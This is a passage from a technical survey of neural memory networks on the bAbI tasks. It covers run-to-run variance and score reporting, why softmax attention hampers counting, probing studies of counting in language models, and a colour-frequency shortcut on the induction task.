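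Averages also depend on who does the training. Rae and colleagues retrained the ordinary DNC and got an average path-finding error of 44.9% ± 29.0. Csordás and Schmidhuber's *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (2019) reports 67.6% ± 8.6 after 500,000 training steps. Their average is close to DeepMind's, but the spread is so small that it is very unlikely any of their runs came near the pass mark. The DNC's results also vary widely between runs outside bAbI. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) reports that, on a task of storing and recalling images of handwritten characters, only two of six DNC runs with the best settings reached the error level the network was capable of.

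Later papers may copy a best-run score as if it were typical. *PonderNet* (2021) lists the DNC's average error over the twenty tasks as 3.8% ± 0.6, in a table captioned as showing averages over five seeds. In DeepMind's original DNC results, 3.8% was the best run and the average was 16.7% ± 7.6. PonderNet's table compares jointly trained networks, but its 4.2% for the end-to-end memory network comes from a version trained separately on each task.

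Some later networks vary little between runs. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) reports the path-finding errors of all 12 joint runs of its best network, which range from 0% to 4.2%. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) reports ten joint runs, all with path-finding errors of 0.21% or less. The path-finding task therefore does not inevitably produce a spread as wide as the DNC's.

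### Failed runs that barely use their memory

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, investigated why identical DNCs perform so differently after training. They trained several copies on individual bAbI tasks, varying only the initialization, and some learned the task while others didn't.

A DNC has two routes to its answer. Its controller, the part that reads the words, feeds the output directly, and it also operates the memory, which feeds the output as well. With $h_t$ for the controller's signal and $\mu_t$ for what the network has just read from memory, the output is

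$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

Franke and colleagues measured the memory's influence by producing answers from the second term alone and comparing them with the full network's answers. High memory use was associated with good performance. In runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the answer.

Their explanation is that the direct route learns faster. Early in training, the memory returns mostly noise, so the controller learns to answer without it and may never start using it. The correlation alone would also fit the reverse explanation, that a network failing for some other reason has nothing useful to store. Franke and colleagues therefore changed the training in two ways. Normalization rescales the signals inside the controller and those that operate the memory to keep them in a steady range. Bypass dropout randomly switches off 10% of the controller's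 direct signal at each training step, which encourages the network to rely on its memory.

They tested each change on a DNC without the links that record the order of writing, because the network hardly used these links when answering bAbI questions. The table gives the mean error over all twenty tasks after joint training, with five runs for each modified version.

| Version | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|
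| Original DNC | 16.7 ± 7.6 |
| Without order links | 17.6 ± 1.6 |
| Without order links, with normalization | 13.6 ± 3.3 |
| Without order links, with bypass dropout | 9.7 ± 2.9 |
| Without order links, with both | 6.3 ± 2.7 |

Bypass dropout, which pushes the network to use its memory, reduced errors more than normalization did. This supports the explanation that the network was underusing its memory, but that doesn't account for every failure. With both changes, the average error was 1.0% on counting, 18.5% on positional reasoning and still 52.1% on induction. Path-finding results still varied widely between runs, with an average error of 43.3% ± 36.7 and a best run of 0.8%, until Franke and colleagues also let the network read the story in both directions.

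Performance on induction also depends on how the network is trained. Sukhbaatar and colleagues solved the task by leaving out the softmax inside the hops at the start of training, and Franke and colleagues solved it by first training on rewritten stories.

### What to state with a score

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and on the spread. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculates that, on a different memory task, detecting a gap between two networks takes 3 seeds if the gap is 20 points, 11 if it is 10 points, and 43 if it is 5 points. Path-finding is far noisier. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two networks with standard deviation $\sigma$ takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs each. With the DNC's spread of 37.4 points, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 55 runs per network. This is only a rough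 guide, because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread and the DNC's isn't, but five runs are clearly too few.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over several seeds, or the median and quartiles when the results are skewed. When each run either solves the task or performs at chance, the number of runs that solve it is more informative than any of these.

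A per-task score on bAbI should therefore come with the following information:

- The version of the dataset. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used 1.1, Henaff and colleagues 1.2. For newly generated stories, give the generator's settings.
- The number of training questions per task, and how many of them went to validation.
- Strong or weak supervision, along with any extra training signal such as the Neural Reasoner's reconstruction.
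- Joint or separate training. With separate training, say whether any settings changed from task to task.
- The number of runs, including the failed ones.
- The mean and spread over all runs for each task, and how many runs passed. Printing every run takes just one more table.
- The best run, if it appears at all, marked as such and with the rule that selected it. A score from the best of ten is not comparable with one from a single run.

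A complete entry for the entity network's path-finding score would list version 1.2, 10,000 questions per task, weak supervision, joint training and five runs. It would also give the error of 70.4% ± 6.1, the fact that no run passed, and the 63.0% error of the run with the lowest validation error.

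## Counting

Task 7 asks how many objects a person is carrying at the end of a story. The procedure starts at zero, adds one for each object the person picks up or receives, subtracts one for each one the person drops or hands over, and gives the total as a number word. Weston and colleagues thought a memory network should be able to do this, but theirs made too many mistakes to pass.

| Sentence | Mary's total | John's total |
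|---|---|---|
| Mary picked up the apple. | 1 | 0 |
| John got the milk. | 1 | 1 |
| Mary took the football. | 2 | 1 |
| Mary gave the apple to John. | 1 | 2 |
| John travelled to the garden. | 1 | 2 |

The answer for Mary is "one" and the answer for John is "two". Three sentences change Mary's total, and a network that misses any one of them will be off by one, whereas fact lookup needs only one good match. The handover also changes the count differently depending on who the question is about. Counting is easier than fact lookup in one respect, because the order of the events doesn't affect the sum.

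Task 8 requires the same tracking as the counting task but asks what a person is holding instead of how many things. With 1,000 training questions, the best memory network of 2015 got 91% on task 8 and 85% on counting. It needed 5,000 questions to pass task 8 and 10,000 to pass counting. These gaps roughly measure how much difficulty counting adds, though task 8 has its own difficulty because its answers can have several words.

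### What softmax does to a count

When a memory network reads its stored sentences, the softmax weights add up to one. Suppose $n$ sentences match the question with score $s$ and $m$ other sentences have a score of zero. The matching sentences together receive the share

$$\frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + m}$$

The table gives this share for five other sentences, with fairly soft attention and with very sharp attention.

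| Matching sentences | Share if $e^s = 10$ | Share if $e^s = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.998 |

If the matching sentences have similar content vectors, the result of the read depends on their number only through the total share of attention they receive. Sharp attention works well for fact lookup because it lets almost nothing through from the irrelevant sentences. It works very poorly for counting, because one match and three matches produce practically the same vector.

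With soft attention, the share of attention on matching sentences changes with the count, but also with the length of the story. The share depends only on the ratio of matches $n$ to other sentences $m$, so with $e^s = 10$, one match among five other sentences and two matches among ten others both give 0.67.

Subtraction causes further trouble. Suppose a pick-up adds to some direction of the content vector and a drop subtracts the same amount. With very sharp attention, $a$ pick-ups and $b$ drops give a reading of $(a-b)/(a+b)$. One pick-up gives 1, as do three. Two pick-ups and a drop give 0.33, although they leave the person holding one object, just as a single pick-up does.

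A network can partly avoid this by keeping its attention very soft. If $\gamma = m/e^s$, the share of attention on matching sentences is $n/(n+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 50$, the shares for one, two and three matches are 0.020, 0.038 and 0.057, which are almost evenly spaced. But then at least 94% of the weight falls on irrelevant sentences, and later steps have to magnify differences of about 0.02.

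The network can also spread the work over several hops. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hops on the tasks jointly. With 10,000 questions per task, the counting error fell from 14.8% to 10.5% to 6.1% as hops were added. With 1,000 questions per task, the errors were 15.9%, 25.4% and 17.9%, so the extra hops helped only when there were enough examples to learn to use them.

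Without the softmax, a read would be a plain sum, which suits counting. Sukhbaatar and colleagues left the softmax out at the start of training, which cut the counting error from 5.7% to 3.2% with 10,000 questions. This only weakly supports the softmax explanation, because the softmax was back in place by the end of training and leaving it out early also helped on tasks that involve no counting.

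### Networks that add as they read

A network can instead update a total as it reads. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a recurrent network such as an LSTM can add to a counter at every word, while a transformer can process its internal state only as many times as it has layers. The entity network also has separate slots, so it can record that Mary picked something up without changing John's total.

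The LSTM has a running state but still got 24.9% of the counting questions wrong after training on 10,000 questions. This may be because the question comes after the story, so the LSTM has to keep a total for every person in one shared state.

The table shows how the error on task 7 fell. "Best" marks a network that its developers picked from several runs.

| Network | Training questions per task | Training | Error (%) |
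|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network, strong supervision | 1,000 | separate | 15 |
| Memory network, strong supervision | 10,000 | separate | 3.3 |
| LSTM | 10,000 | separate | 24.9 |
| End-to-end memory network, larger version | 10,000 | separate, best | 2.0 |
| Entity network | 10,000 | separate, best | 0 |
| Neural Turing machine, the DNC's predecessor | 10,000 | joint, all runs | 18.7 ± 3.2 |
| Sparse DNC | 10,000 | joint, best | 0.2 |
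| Sparse DNC | 10,000 | joint, all runs | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Network from *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* | 10,000 | joint, all runs | 0.30 ± 0.21 |

Rae and colleagues measured the neural Turing machine, the sparse DNC and a jointly trained LSTM. The LSTM's average error was 18.2% ± 1.1, so an unlucky seed does not explain its failure.

Weston and colleagues' scores with 1,000 questions suggest where the early memory networks lost points. The original version, which could read only two sentences, scored 68%. Letting the network choose its number of hops raised this to 78%, and representing short word sequences, which show who gave what to whom, raised it to 86%. All the extensions together scored 85%, the same as the story-only floor for this task.

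An error of 0.2% on task 7 doesn't show that a network could count beyond three. A typical story has three objects, so nobody can hold more than three and the network needs only four answers, from "none" to "three". It could learn separately which patterns of events go with each answer. The soft-attention shares of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.86 are also far enough apart for a readout to distinguish when the story length varies little. A test of more general counting would need stories with more objects and totals larger than any in the training data.

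### How far a transformer can count

Theorists have studied this question mostly for transformers, using simpler tasks such as counting how often a symbol occurs. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) found that a single-layer transformer encoder could not learn to count all the symbols in parallel. A deeper encoder might instead add one to an internal counter in each layer. But $N$ layers can perform only $N$ steps in sequence, so the counter would stop at about $N$ or a fixed multiple of it.

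*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a single layer can count without going step by step. One gives each word in the vocabulary its own axis and spreads attention evenly over the text, which produces a histogram with each word's count as one coordinate. This works for text of any length if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. With fewer dimensions, the words' vectors overlap and interfere with one another's counts. When the vocabulary is at least twice the number of dimensions, the error on some texts of length $n$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

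The other method needs far fewer dimensions. It puts nearly all the attention on occurrences of the word being counted and recovers the count from the resulting share, as in the softmax calculation above. This requires inverting a curve of the form $1/x$, and Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part of the network that does the inversion must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Small transformers trained to count became less accurate once the vocabulary exceeded the number of dimensions. Networks trained on short texts or small vocabularies also failed on longer or larger ones. The versions of Google's Gemini and Gemma language models available at the time counted well in texts made of two symbols and worse as the vocabulary grew.

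The vocabulary limit is unlikely to explain failures on bAbI task 7, because the task doesn't require a count for every word. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' separately trained networks did fall short of the limit, with vectors of only 20 numbers for a vocabulary of 177 words. But one axis per person would be enough for this task, with gains positive and losses negative, and a typical story has four people.

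Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can, in principle, recognize any property of word counts that polynomial inequalities can define, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another. The practical questions are how large the network's weights must be and whether training finds them.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, calculated the size of the weights for one attention layer that counts the spaces in a sentence ending in a special boundary symbol. In a sentence made only of $n$ spaces, the representation of the count sits at $n/(n+\gamma)$ on a line, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the boundary symbol relative to one space. This is the same curve as in the softmax calculation, and the gaps between successive counts shrink as $n$ grows.

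Without the softmax, attention is a weighted sum and every space moves the representation by the same amount, so the layer counts exactly to any length with weights of constant size. With softmax, how large the weights must be depends on the readout. If the network outputs a single number that is then rounded, $\gamma$ must be on the order of $L^2$ to count up to $L$, and the largest weight vectors must grow in proportion to $L$. Shaffy and colleagues also examined layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed length.

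| Arrangement | Growth of the largest weight vector needed to count to $L$ |
|---|---|
| No softmax, no normalization | constant |
| Softmax, normalization after attention, learned scale | $L^{3/4}$ |
| Softmax, no normalization | $L$ |
| Softmax, normalization before attention, learned scale | $L$ |
| Softmax, normalization after attention, fixed scale | $L^{3/2}$ |
| Softmax, normalization before attention, fixed scale | impossible beyond a certain length |

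The second row is surprising because one would expect a vector's length to carry the count, and normalization discards that length. Normalization turns the line into an arc, where evenly spaced counts stay nearly even for longer. In training experiments, two of the three growth rates that Shaffy and colleagues tested matched the predictions, but the optimizer did not reach the rate predicted for the arc with a learned scale.

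A readout with a separate output vector for each possible count avoids the growing weights, because it only needs the counts to be in order, not evenly spaced. However, the winning answer's lead shrinks from about $10^{-3}$ at a maximum length of 100 to $10^{-6}$ at 1,000. The bAbI networks have this kind of readout and only four counts to separate, which helps explain why a softmax network can pass task 7.

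### Counts inside models that answer wrongly

So far the suspects have been the steps that collect the facts and add them up. Work on language models in 2026 has drawn attention to the last step. Researchers train a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the correct count from a model's internal state, and compare its predictions with the model's answers. (Probing as a general test for mechanisms comes up again in a later section.)

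Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave models short passages and asked questions such as how many cats appeared in them. The passages varied in length and also contained other animals, so the models could not infer the count from length alone. The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Garcia repeated parts of the work on Mistral-7B, Pythia-410M and Qwen3-14B. Linear probes predicted the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. At the final position, where the model produces its answer, they did so from the second layer onwards. Yet when Garcia took the highest-scoring of the nine digits as the answer, Qwen3-8B was right only 13.7% of the time.

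Garcia proposes a geometric explanation. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final state with a row of numbers for that token. The direction in which the state encodes the count is almost at right angles to the rows for the digits. The cosine between them was at most 0.032, no higher than for random directions, while a direction the model did use for its output reached 0.115.

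Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits, which contain 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on four tasks when the answer had to be a digit.

| Task | Original model (%) | Nine rows retrained (%) | Probe, rounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things in a passage | 13.7 | 60.7 | 98.7 |
| Letters | 49.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Addition | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |
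| Length of a list | 57.7 | 99.2 | 100 |

The controls are fairly thorough. Probes trained on shuffled labels found nothing, with an average $R^2$ of −0.04. When Garcia swapped the retrained rows among the digits, accuracy fell to about chance. Retraining the rows on counting aligned them with the count, but retraining them on arithmetic didn't. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which the readout already worked, replacing the rows reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%.

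The repair worked best for the smallest counts, with accuracy of 92% for one, 100% for two and 80% for three, but 31% for seven. When the model could write freely, its accuracy with the new rows was 0%, because it started with words instead of a digit. Retraining part of the attention layers gave 83.1% ± 7.2 in free writing, on a mixture of tasks. In a single run, retraining the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave 96%, even though the correct digit still ranked 3,384th when Garcia applied the output rows directly to the last layer. Counting can therefore improve without better alignment with the digit rows.

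Two studies of models that process images or video found that the models encode counts that often don't appear in their answers. *RepProbe* (2026) asked video models how often an action was repeated and trained a probe on the state from which the model produces its answer. The model's output layer is a linear map of that state, so the probe had no more capacity than that layer. The probe recovered the count, while the model's answers clustered on a few numbers. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a probe that output one number did poorly, especially in later layers, but one that chose among separate classes did well. A probe may therefore fail only because the counts don't lie along a straight line, even though the model encodes them.

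A model can also have a high $R^2$ and still get most counts wrong. If the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 0.26, and rounding gives the right count about 95% of the time. If the counts 1 to 100 are equally common, the same $R^2$ corresponds to a typical error of 2.9, and rounding gives the right count only about one time in seven. The share of exactly correct counts is a better measure.

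Measured this way, the count is sometimes missing. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counts beyond the range they answer reliably. No location inside the models gave the exact number more than 11% of the time, which was worse than the models' own answers. Only a weakened signal for "more" or "fewer" remained. The readout explanation can't account for these errors, because there was no exact total to read out.

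### Testing the readout explanation against its rivals

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. According to the tokenization explanation, models miscount because tokens don't correspond to the things being counted. According to the attention explanation, the softmax gives each item less weight as a list grows, so the model loses track of the items. Under both explanations, the model never forms a good total.

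Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven chat models of 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in the same 1,300 lists, each with 3 to 15 items. Some lists consisted of random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models did better on these lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The random strings are also more distinctive, which may have helped, but the extra tokens didn't make counting harder, as they should have if tokenization were the problem.

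The errors didn't look like a gradual loss of attention. Qwen 2.5-32B counted every common-word list of ten items correctly but only 5% of those with eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. It and several other models often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. When OLMo 2-32B was wrong, it favored a few middle-sized numbers, while Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low.

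On the questions each model got wrong, a probe still found the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was about 7%, and always guessing the most common true count among the errors gave 11% to 26%. A probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained to predict the model's wrong answer was accurate 40% to 76% of the time.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested five models on lists of one word repeated ten times, where each word was exactly one token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8" and Llama-3.2-3B answered "14", while the two larger Qwen models were right. The three errors therefore can't have been caused by words being split into several tokens.

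Venkatesh also measured how evenly each model spread its attention over the list, and found that none concentrated it on a few positions. The spread was much the same in the two models that counted correctly (2.04 and 2.13) as in the three that did not (2.05 to 2.17).

In the failing models, the wrong number appeared in a feed-forward layer about 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Switching this layer off in Llama-3.2-1B changed some answers but corrected none. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the layer's output with an average moved the answers closer to the truth. Separating the words with commas made that model count correctly.

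These results suggest that the failure occurs late in the network rather than in tokenization or attention, at least for short lists and immediate answers. But they don't establish a single readout problem with a single fix. Garcia locates the fault in the digit rows, while Venkatesh locates it in a layer that overwrites a correct total before it reaches those rows. Ait Hou and colleagues scaled down and reversed the output of a late layer. This repaired about 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, although Gemma made the same kind of error. Even in Qwen 2.5-32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182.

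The probes in the two list studies also have a weakness. Every item in those lists counts, so the total rises with the length of the text, and a probe may be detecting length. Acharya and colleagues found the same shortcut in letter counting. Length gives the correct answer for these lists, but detecting it doesn't show that a model can select Mary's pick-ups and ignore everything else. Garcia's passages include other animals and vary in length, so they are a better guide to task 7.

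The probes also do not show an unlimited ability to count. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 for every list and was never right after rounding.

The readout explanation may matter less for the original bAbI networks than for language models. Garcia argues that training pulls each digit's row towards the states that usually come before that digit, and in ordinary text these mostly involve things such as dates and numbered lists. In task 7, every number word the network must produce answers a counting question, so this cause of misalignment is absent. Tokenization is not a factor either, because the networks read whole words. Their counting failures more likely arise in finding or adding up the facts.

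### Telling the three failures apart

A wrong count can mean that the network missed some of the relevant facts, found them all but never formed the total, or formed the total but didn't express it. A tester can tell these failures apart with three experiments.

| Failure | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts not found | Remove every sentence except the supporting facts | Accuracy rises sharply |
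| Total not formed | Train a probe to predict the exact total | The probe does no better than one that knows only the story's length |
| Total not expressed | Freeze the network and retrain only the readout | Accuracy rises towards that of the probe |

The first experiment is easy to run because the bAbI files list the supporting facts for each question. Shorter stories also leave fewer irrelevant sentences to dilute a softmax read, so a sensible control would remove the same number of sentences at random while keeping the supporting facts. Another check is to ask task 8's question about the same story, since a network that can list what Mary is carrying but gives the wrong number has evidently found the facts.

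The 2015 results already contain a crude version of this test. On counting, the end-to-end network scored within about two points of the strongly supervised one. This suggests that the main obstacle was computing the total rather than finding the facts, though the comparison is limited because the networks differ. The network trained with the two-sentence rule of thumb scored far lower, and missing facts are a more likely cause there.

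The probe needs the controls described above: shuffled labels, a baseline given the length, and a score for exactly correct totals. The tester should also try a probe that treats each total as a separate class before concluding that the total is missing. Leaving one total out of the training data is also useful, because a probe that has only learned to recognize familiar kinds of story will fail on it. Ait Hou and colleagues' probes passed this test when the omitted total lay between totals in the training data, with more than 70% correct for lists of 11 to 14 items. They failed only beyond the trained range.

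In the third experiment, the tester retrains only the network's readout, which in a memory network is the matrix $W$, on the network's final states. If the probe is accurate but the new readout is not, the total is probably present in an earlier layer and overwritten later. For language models, accuracy has to be measured both when the model must answer with a digit and when it can write freely, because the results can differ widely. Garcia found 60.7% accuracy in the first case and 0% in the second for the same repair.

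Asking a language model to number the items before it answers is a popular remedy that works very well. Ait Hou and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B to about 98% or more. But this improvement doesn't show whether the model had failed to compute the total or had computed it but couldn't express it, because numbering puts the running total in the text and the model then only has to copy the last number.

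Breaking down the errors takes little work and often narrows the search for the cause before any of these experiments are run. If accuracy falls as the number of pick-ups and drops rises, even among stories with the same answer, the network has trouble finding or adding the facts. If accuracy depends mainly on which number word is correct, the more likely cause is the readout or a preference for certain answers. If the network is right on stories with only pick-ups but too high whenever something was dropped or given away, it has learned to add but not to subtract.

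## Basic induction

In the complete Task 16 stories that researchers have published, nine sentences give the species of five animals and the colors of four, and the question asks for the color of the fifth. A solver has to find that animal's species, find another animal of the same species, and report the second animal's color. The sentence that contains the answer shares no content word with the question, so a network can reach it only through the two sentences that give the animals' species.

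Weston and colleagues placed the task next to task 15, basic deduction, in which sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude fears. Deduction takes two sentences because one of them describes the whole species. An induction story has no such sentence, so the solver has to infer the species' trait from one member and apply it to another.

The vector solver that Lee and colleagues built by hand makes this extra step explicit. Let $s$ stand for the species lion, $l$ for Lily, $b$ for Brian and $g$ for green, all vectors of length one. The solver stores "Lily is a lion" as $sl^\top$ and "Lily is green" as $lg^\top$, and multiplies them:

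$$(sl^\top)(lg^\top) = s(l^\top l)g^\top = sg^\top$$

The result, $sg^\top$, means that lions are green, which is not stated in the story. To find Brian's color, the solver multiplies $sb^\top$, which stores "Brian is a lion", by $b$ to get $s$, then multiplies $s^\top$ by $sg^\top$ to get green.

### The weights at each hop

A trained network has to learn a similar chain on its own. Sukhbaatar and colleagues print the weights of their end-to-end memory network for a story followed by the question "What color is Greg?" The network correctly answered "yellow".

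| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian is a frog. | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Lily is gray. | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brian is yellow. | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Julius is green. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greg is a frog. | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The three hops carry out the three steps in order. The first hop also puts a little weight on each sentence about a color, probably because the question contains the word "color".

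At the second hop, the network's state holds "Greg" from the question and "frog" from the first read. This hop is difficult because the weight has to move from "Greg is a frog", which matches both words, to "Brian is a frog", which matches only one. The third hop has the same difficulty, since "Brian is a frog" has more in common with the state than "Brian is yellow" does. A network that weighted sentences only by shared words would keep returning to the sentence it had just read.

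It can avoid this because it learns different sentence vectors for each hop, so a name can count in a sentence's favor at one hop and against it at the next. Suppose the vector for "Greg" is $g$ in the question and at the first hop but $-g/2$ at the second, with $-h/2$ for "Brian" and $f$ for "frog". Suppose also that the vectors of different words are at right angles, and ignore the remaining words. After the first read the state is $g + (f - g/2) = f + g/2$, and the match scores at the second hop are

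$$\text{Greg is a frog: } (f + g/2)\cdot(f - g/2) = |f|^2 - |g|^2/4$$

$$\text{Brian is a frog: } (f + g/2)\cdot(f - h/2) = |f|^2$$

Brian's sentence scores higher by $|g|^2/4$. The printed weights of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to a difference of about 3.9. This is one arrangement that would work, and the trained network may use another.

### Two hops are too few

With two hops, the original memory network could find the sentence giving Greg's species and a sentence naming another animal of that species. Neither contains a color, so the readout had to guess one, which explains the score of 27%.

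Once Weston and colleagues let the network make more hops, its best version needed only 100 training questions to reach 95% on induction, compared with 250 on fact lookup. Much of this speed comes from the marked supporting facts, which identify the sentence to choose at every hop, so training can correct each step separately.

The end-to-end network has no such guidance, but it needs three hops too. The table gives its error on task 16 after joint training.

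| Hops | Error, 1,000 questions per task (%) | Error, 10,000 questions per task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 46.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

A second hop barely improves accuracy and a third nearly solves the task, as one would expect if the chain is useful only when it is complete. But the one-hop network is right more than half the time, although it can't follow the chain. The original memory network made two hops and got 27%. One difference is that the original network keeps a single sentence at each hop, and it learns from the marked facts to keep sentences about species. The end-to-end network can blend every sentence about a color in a single read, which is enough for about 50% accuracy.

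### An error that hardly changes

Many other networks that learn without marked facts also end up with an error near 50%. Rae and colleagues trained six kinds of network jointly, and each had an average error on induction between 53.0% and 54.0%. *Universal Recurrent Event Memories for Streaming Data* (2023) reports an error of 48.5% for a network with an external memory trained on induction alone. The table gives more results with 10,000 training questions per task.

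| Network | Training | Error on task 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | separate | 51.9 |
| End-to-end memory network, softmax from the start | separate, best | 48.6 |
| DMN+, from *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* | best | 45.3 |
| DNC | joint, all runs | 53.6 ± 1.9 |
| Entity network | joint, all runs | 53.3 ± 1.2 |
| Bidirectional DNC of Franke and colleagues | joint, all runs | 52.6 ± 1.6 |
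| Network from *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* | joint, all runs | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

Guessing would give an error of 75%, so these networks have learned something. The length of the chain can't be the whole reason they don't learn more, because some of them pass both task 3, which also needs three supporting facts, and task 15, which also involves animals and their species.

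| Network | Three supporting facts, error (%) | Deduction, error (%) | Induction, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional DNC | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 52.6 ± 1.6 |
| Network from *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

The second network's average error was below 0.7% on every task except induction, including 0.04% on path-finding. Its induction error stayed between 45.0% and 50.8% across ten runs. A general weakness at multi-step reasoning would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

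### Counting colors instead of comparing animals

Franke and colleagues found a likely cause in the stories, where the correct color tends to appear more often than the others. Each story has four colored animals, and there are only four colors. The correct color must appear at least once, on the animal that supplies the answer. If the other three animals had random colors, the correct color would appear 1.75 times on average and each of the other colors 0.75 times. A network could therefore often be right by answering with the most common color, ignoring the species and even the question.

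They sorted the 9,000 training stories by how often the correct color appears:

| Correct color in the story | Stories | Share (%) | Right answers from naming the most common color |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often than any other | 3,449 | 38.3 | all |
| Tied with one other color | 1,370 | 15.2 | half |
| Only once | 4,181 | 46.5 | at most a quarter |

The first two rows give $3{,}449 + 685 = 4{,}134$ right answers, or 45.9%. In the third row, the network guesses among four colors and is right a quarter of the time if all four animals have different colors, but if another color appears two or three times, it picks that color and is always wrong. The shortcut therefore scores between 45.9% and 57.5%, depending on how many of the third row's 4,181 stories have four different colors.

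Franke and colleagues count a one-in-four chance for all 4,181 cases and conclude that the shortcut succeeds more than half the time, but their estimate is an upper limit. When the correct color appears once, each of the other three animals has one of the three remaining colors. If those colors were random, only 6 of the 27 combinations would include all three, and the shortcut would score about 48.5% overall.

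The limits correspond to error rates of 42.5% and 54.1%, and every network in the longer table above falls between them. The shortcut also explains why Kaushik and Lipton's network did about as well on induction without the real question. Lee and colleagues, Franke and colleagues and *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* each print a full task 16 story, but naming the most common color gives the correct answer in all three, so these examples don't distinguish the shortcut from induction.

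A memory network can use this shortcut with almost no training. If a read puts equal weight on the four sentences about colors, each color counts in proportion to its frequency, and the readout only has to choose the strongest. Softmax produces nearly equal weights early in training, when the match scores are still small. This also explains why the one-hop network succeeds.

A network that has learned the shortcut has trouble learning the real chain, because the sentences about species contain no colors. Moving attention weight to those sentences weakens the blend that produces its right answers, and accuracy recovers only when all three reads work together. Because training proceeds by small improvements, the network can keep using the shortcut indefinitely. The 12 runs in *Metalearned Neural Memory* appear to have reached two separate solutions. Eleven had an error of 1% or less and one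 had an error of 49.2%, so the published average of 4.6% ± 13.4 does not reflect the result of any single run.

This evidence is indirect, because a network could score 48% without naming the most common color. A direct test is to compute accuracy separately for the three groups of questions in the table above. A network that uses the shortcut should get nearly everything right in the first group, about half in the second and at most about 25% in the third. One that has learned induction should do about equally well in all three. Accuracy on the third group is therefore a better test of induction than the overall score.

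### Linear start

Researchers have found two ways to train a network past the shortcut without marking supporting facts. The earlier is linear start, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues used in 2015. They began training with the softmax removed from every hop, so each read was a sum of the sentences weighted by their raw match scores. When the validation error stopped falling, they put the softmax back and continued training.

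| Training questions | Softmax from the start, error (%) | Linear start, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 48.6 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as 53.6%, but its results table gives 52.1%.) Linear start did little on the other tasks. With 10,000 questions, it lowered the mean error over all twenty tasks from 9.4% to 7.2%, or about 44 points summed across the tasks. The error on induction alone fell by 48.5 points, so the other nineteen tasks together got slightly worse.

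Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that linear start helps to avoid local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. The shortcut fits that description, and the calculation suggests why removing the softmax would help. With softmax, match scores near zero give every sentence about the same weight, so the first reads already contain the color blend. Without it, scores near zero give reads near zero, so the network has no blend to rely on. A useful match in the chain can also grow without taking weight away from the other sentences.

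Linear start doesn't always work. In one version of the network, every hop used the same sentence vectors. With linear start and joint training on 10,000 questions per task, that version had an error of 49.2% on induction, against 0.4% for the standard version. Shared vectors make it harder for a name to count in favor of a sentence at one hop and against it at the next. A larger network that also shared its vectors across hops got path-finding down to 2.3% but had an error of 51.8% on induction. (Changes to a network's design or learning rule can also determine whether it learns task 16, which a later section takes up.)

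### Training first on stories without repeats

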